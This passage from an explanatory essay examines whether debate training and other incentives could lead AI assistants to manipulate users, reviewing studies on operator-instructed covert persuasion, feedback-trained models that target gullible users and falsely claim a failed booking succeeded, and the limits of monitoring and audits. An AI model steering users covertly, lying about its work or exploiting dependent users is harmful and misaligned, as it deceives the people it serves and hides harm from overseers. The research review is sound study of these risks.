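The argument depends on all three claims. But disproving the one about debate training wouldn't show that assistants are safe, because models can also learn to persuade in other ways.

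The evidence is mixed on whether a long-term relationship makes manipulation easier. Persuasive models misled judges more when they had no opponent, and an assistant usually has none. But personal facts and memory made little difference in most experiments, and there are no results yet from the long trials on how well an assistant persuades someone who has come to trust it. The remaining questions are whether skill learned in debate carries over to conversations with users and what would make a model use it.

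### Whether the skill carries over

No published experiment appears to have trained a model through debate and then measured its influence on ordinary users. Debate experiments measure judges' verdicts, and the models in user experiments learned to persuade in some other way. The closest evidence comes from models trained directly to persuade.

Such models can learn persuasion skills from one listener that also work on others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade one other model. The trained model also became more persuasive with two listener models from different developers. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained on a single listener, Qwen3-14B, persuaded that listener 52% of the time. It succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and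 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in its training. Persuaders that relied on instructions alone did worse with all three listeners.

These listeners were all language models, which may share weaknesses that people lack. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that some of the persuasive skill a model learned on simulated listeners carried over to people. They trained a Llama model to write sales pitches that appealed to simulated customers. When real people compared its pitches with the untrained model's, they chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), which is a small advantage but clearly better than chance.

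*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* measured how different kinds of training affect a model's influence on people. The researchers began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, training it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had persuaded readers more. Then 835 Americans read either neutral texts or texts on ten political issues written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages.

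The model changed opinions more after imitating persuasive arguments than after the conspiracy training alone (d = 0.30). Preference optimization added almost nothing (d = 0.03), although it is the stage most like debate training, which also rewards the more convincing of two speeches. This is only weak evidence that contests don't teach persuasion, because the preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the model had already imitated. Also, with about 175 people in each group, the result is compatible with a further gain of up to about 0.24.

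On average, GPT-4's texts in this study changed opinions no more than the neutral ones did, which conflicts with most of the experiments described earlier. Yet in a supplementary analysis in the same paper, GPT-4's texts changed opinions more than the neutral ones at all three levels of initial agreement examined. This is hard to reconcile with the equal averages. The finding that a model can learn to persuade by imitation fits other research, but there is little reason to trust the effect sizes.

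### What debate practises and what it leaves out

A debater practises choosing evidence, stating it briefly and preparing for the reply. An assistant could use these skills to change a user's mind. For instance, it could tell the woman with the job offer about the probation period and answer her objection about the higher salary before she raised it.

Even these abilities aren't exactly the ones a chat requires. Debate speeches are limited in length, so training teaches a model to get the most from a few claims. The AI that beat champion debaters in conversation did so largely by making many claims.

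Better reasoning might also carry over from debate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debate strategies selected for persuasiveness with strategies selected for leading to correct answers. The persuasive strategies usually lost less accuracy on new questions, though the others often did better on the questions used for selection. A model that improved in this way would give better advice, and its users might be right to find it more convincing.

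Debate hardly exercises the abilities an assistant would need to manipulate the woman with the job offer. Getting her to talk about her sister would be useful, but a debater has little to gain from a judge's family history when the question is about a science-fiction story. Mentioning her sister just before she decides would also help, but the rules of a debate determine when each side speaks. Months of kindness might make her more receptive, but a debater gets no reward after the verdict.

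Debate also gives a model no practice in hiding its goal, because the judge knows which answer each side is defending. An assistant trying to get the woman to stay, however, can hide that it is arguing for anything.

Other kinds of training could teach some of these abilities. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the researchers tracked signals inside the listener model that they took to represent feeling heard and being open to persuasion. Both the trained and the untrained persuader raised the signal for feeling heard, but only the trained one raised the signal for openness. It had practised by talking with the listener it had to persuade, as an assistant talks with its user, whereas a debater mostly addresses a judge who is weighing two cases.

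Debate training probably improves a model's arguments in conversation, but it probably helps much less with the parts of manipulation that depend on a relationship. Both judgements rest on what debate rewards and on experiments with other kinds of training.

### An operator's instruction

The simplest motive for a model to manipulate users is an instruction to do so. Operators, the companies that build products on a model, usually write instructions that users never see. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect of one such instruction. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, and promised them the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with one of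 five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
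| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Because the neutral and persuasive chatbots used the same five models, the instruction explains the 34-point difference between them. Without it, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in similar language. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so an operator could probably have used any of them.

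The instruction gave the models a goal, but they largely chose their own methods. They praised nearly every sponsored book and attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Of these methods, caveats and flat descriptions were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign the methods at random. If the methods did influence people's choices, the models steered them mainly by making the other books look less appealing.

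Debate would be poor training for this method, because a debater that neglected the other answer would gain little while an opponent argued for it. But all five models could already steer people when told to, without special training. Something other than a lack of persuasive skill therefore keeps today's assistants from steering their users, and any skill gained from debate would add to an ability they already have.

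The same method would work with the job offer. Suppose the woman's assistant came from a careers service that her current employer paid for, and the employer had told the service to encourage people to stay. The assistant could describe the new job accurately but without enthusiasm and add a caveat to each of its attractions, and she would find nothing false even if she checked every sentence.

It is harder to say whether the book buyers were manipulated, meaning influenced in a way they wouldn't endorse. Salvi and colleagues let them exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups, and the researchers conclude that the models had created real conviction. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, a drop equal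 to roughly one in seven of the people who had kept it.

Most buyers therefore stood by their choice once they understood what had happened. But most people in every group had preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much which book they chose. Someone who moved or stayed because of a hidden instruction might react more strongly.

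In an earlier experiment on this kind of influence, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that had no advertisements, worked personalized advertisements into its answers, or did so with labels. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled advertisements higher. Once they learned about the practice, they called it manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

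### Incentives that nobody writes down

A model can give the same reply because an instruction told it to or because training gave it an incentive to. A person writes an instruction, so someone is responsible for it, an auditor can read it, and the operator can delete it. Training can leave a tendency in the model's weights that nobody intended. The tendency remains wherever the model is deployed, nobody can find it by reading the instructions, and it may appear only with certain users.

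*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could happen. The researchers started with a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which had ordinary safety training and behaved well in almost all the situations they tested. They had it talk to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model on this feedback, had it talk to more users, and repeated the process.

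The model learned different behaviors depending on what earned approval. Some simulated users said they were tempted to use drugs and rewarded the model for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them to use drugs. Others wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Because these users disliked hearing about the error, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

Later, Williams and colleagues set up the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information, which suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged these users and gave everyone else sound advice. The targeting still emerged when the background information didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

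The researchers' attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding standard safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the model being trained learned to talk people out of the trip instead of lying, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

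This experiment used an old, small model, and the researchers programmed some users to reward harmful behaviour. It shows what a model can learn from such an incentive, but not how many real users provide one. It also gives little evidence that a model would cultivate a user over a long period. Rewarding the model for results up to ten steps ahead made its behaviour no more harmful than rewarding it for results one or two steps ahead, though the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

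Williams and colleagues also explain that this danger is smaller when the feedback comes from paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its reply and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The same is true of a judge in a debate. Targeted manipulation needs a reward from the person the model is trying to influence and some information about that person. Debate training provides neither, though training on user feedback can provide both. A company that trained a model through debate and then refined it on users' ratings could still end up with a persuasive model that had learned whom to target.

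### Habits from contests and one-sided argument

A model trained to win might become less honest even without targeting anyone. El and Zou tested a setup closer to a debate, in which two messages competed for the same audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version that most of them preferred.

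Deception rose in most cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase. In Llama's posts, the share fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches stayed below 3% for both models. Competition for approval seems to make a model somewhat more likely to deceive, but not consistently, and most of its messages stay accurate.

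In this contest, neither message could include a rebuttal of the other. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, training with a critic kept the solver from learning to fool its judge. That would help an assistant's user only if the model had learned to be accurate in general, not just when an opponent is present. Nobody seems to have tested which of the two a model learns from debate.

A model might also bring its habit of taking sides into ordinary conversation. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, after removing any that used deception. Simulated users then expressed doubt about 600 claims of different kinds to the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. A grader recorded whether the model's first reply tried to change the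 user's mind.

Training the model on honest arguments about harmless subjects apparently taught it to argue about any subject. The rate at which it tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. The rate rose from 25% to 33% for claims that would weaken human control of AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. Before training, the model tended to give a balanced reply. Afterwards, it often took a definite position for or against the claim.

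These results show how often the model tried to persuade, not whether anyone would have believed it. The training examples may also have made the habit especially easy to learn, because each presented a claim as a user's message and a one-sided argument as the reply, much like an ordinary chat. Debate, by contrast, has rules, assigned sides and a judge, and a model could learn to argue only when these are present. But debate training also gives a model far more practice at defending whatever answer it has been given. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* drew on the same collection of arguments to make a different model more persuasive to people, so similar material may increase both the ability and the inclination to persuade.

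Of the possible motives, debate training seems most likely to leave behind a habit of arguing. That would make an assistant opinionated, but not necessarily manipulative. If it told the woman plainly that she should turn the job down, she could recognise that as advice. The habit becomes more dangerous when an operator's instruction or a reward from users gives the assistant something particular to argue for.

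### What researchers see in everyday conversations

Laboratory studies can show that a motive is possible, but not how often assistants influence people harmfully. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in five models' replies to simulated requests for everyday advice. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same topics.

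The figure sounds alarming because the study defines persuasion so broadly. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of replies, and encouragement also counted. By this standard, any assistant that gives a reason for its advice is persuading. People used negative emotions and personal stories more than the models did, and some made threats, which the models never did. The study is good evidence that assistants argue even when nobody asks them to, but it doesn't show that they manipulate.

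*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, other Claude models read the conversations and rated the risk that a user would come to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really her own, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect her values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, rather than actual disempowerment, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user believed or did afterwards.

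Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they wrote software (under 1%). There were signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

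A rate per conversation can understate the risk in a long relationship. If each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of being a severe case, someone who talked with Claude every evening for a year would have about a 24% chance of at least one. The risk isn't independent or equal, though. Severe cases were concentrated in certain topics and among users who were vulnerable, attached to the AI or dependent on it, so most people would have none, while a few might have many.

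These cases also look different from the manipulation a skilled debater might attempt. The model most often confirmed what users already suspected, such as that their family was conspiring against them, and users kept asking for more confirmation. It seldom talked anyone out of a belief. In other conversations, it wrote messages for people to send to partners or relatives, and some who sent them later said the words weren't their own. This behavior is closer to sycophancy, which memory can increase, than to argument. The study didn't test for intent, so it can't show how many cases involved a motive.

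Users' ratings could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval was also above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Ratings can therefore correct only the harms that people notice. In the same sample, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

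Companies usually train on more than raw ratings. They often train a preference model to predict which replies people would favour, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one, which Anthropic had trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing replies by its scores didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. A reward of this kind wouldn't create the incentive that Williams and colleagues studied or remove a tendency the model already had.

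### Checks on a deployed assistant

An assistant with both the skill and a motive to manipulate users might still fail. A user can ask a friend, look things up, switch to another assistant, or stop trusting this one after some bad advice. The company that runs the assistant can also watch for manipulation across millions of conversations, which no single judge could do. Some experiments make assistants look more powerful by removing such checks. Salvi and colleagues, for example, asked the book buyers not to search the web for information about the books.

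Other sources help only if people consult them. Reviews can help someone choose a laptop, but not decide whether to live near her sister. Her friends could help with that, but she may not ask them if she has come to prefer the assistant's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of this shift with a sycophantic AI. About a quarter of the Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence came from people who seemed to have nobody else to turn to. Outside advice is probably the weakest check on an assistant for the decisions where its knowledge of the user is most useful.

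Leaving an assistant becomes harder for a user as the relationship goes on. A new assistant wouldn't know about her savings or her father-in-law's birthday, so she would have to explain everything again. She might also miss the old one. These obstacles wouldn't stop someone who was convinced that her assistant had manipulated her, but they matter more to someone who only vaguely suspects it.

Users' distrust of a chatbot depends on whether they notice its bias. Only 22% of the people who talked with the openly persuasive book chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when it had instructions to hide its aim. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted, so people's main difficulty was noticing the bias at all. Labels helped people identify the promoted books but didn't significantly reduce how many chose them.

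A long relationship both helps and hinders this check. It gives the user more chances to notice a pattern, such as the assistant bringing up her sister whenever she mentions the job, but months of good advice on other subjects make an innocent explanation more plausible.

Monitoring by the company can work even if the user notices nothing. Sharma and colleagues show that it can be done on a large scale. In a sample that people had also rated, their first automated filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe risks. But their privacy rules restricted them to examining one conversation at a time. A question about the woman's sister looks harmless in any single transcript. To see that it comes up only when the woman is about to decide something, a monitor would have to compare several months of her conversations, which would mean examining her private life much more closely.

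Average scores can also hide harm to a small group. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity after training as before. An assistant that manipulated only a few dependent users could also pass such tests.

An operator who instructs a model to manipulate users has little reason to report it, so Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of instructions and of how models behave. An outside auditor could find a hidden instruction to promote certain books by reading it, but reading instructions wouldn't reveal a tendency that the model had learned from its users. To find one, the auditor could send the same request from two invented users, one independent and one who relies on the assistant for everything, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues used this kind of comparison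 to show that their model targeted particular users. For an assistant with memory, the invented users would also need months of past conversations, because the assistant might treat a new account well and still exploit someone it had learned a great deal about.
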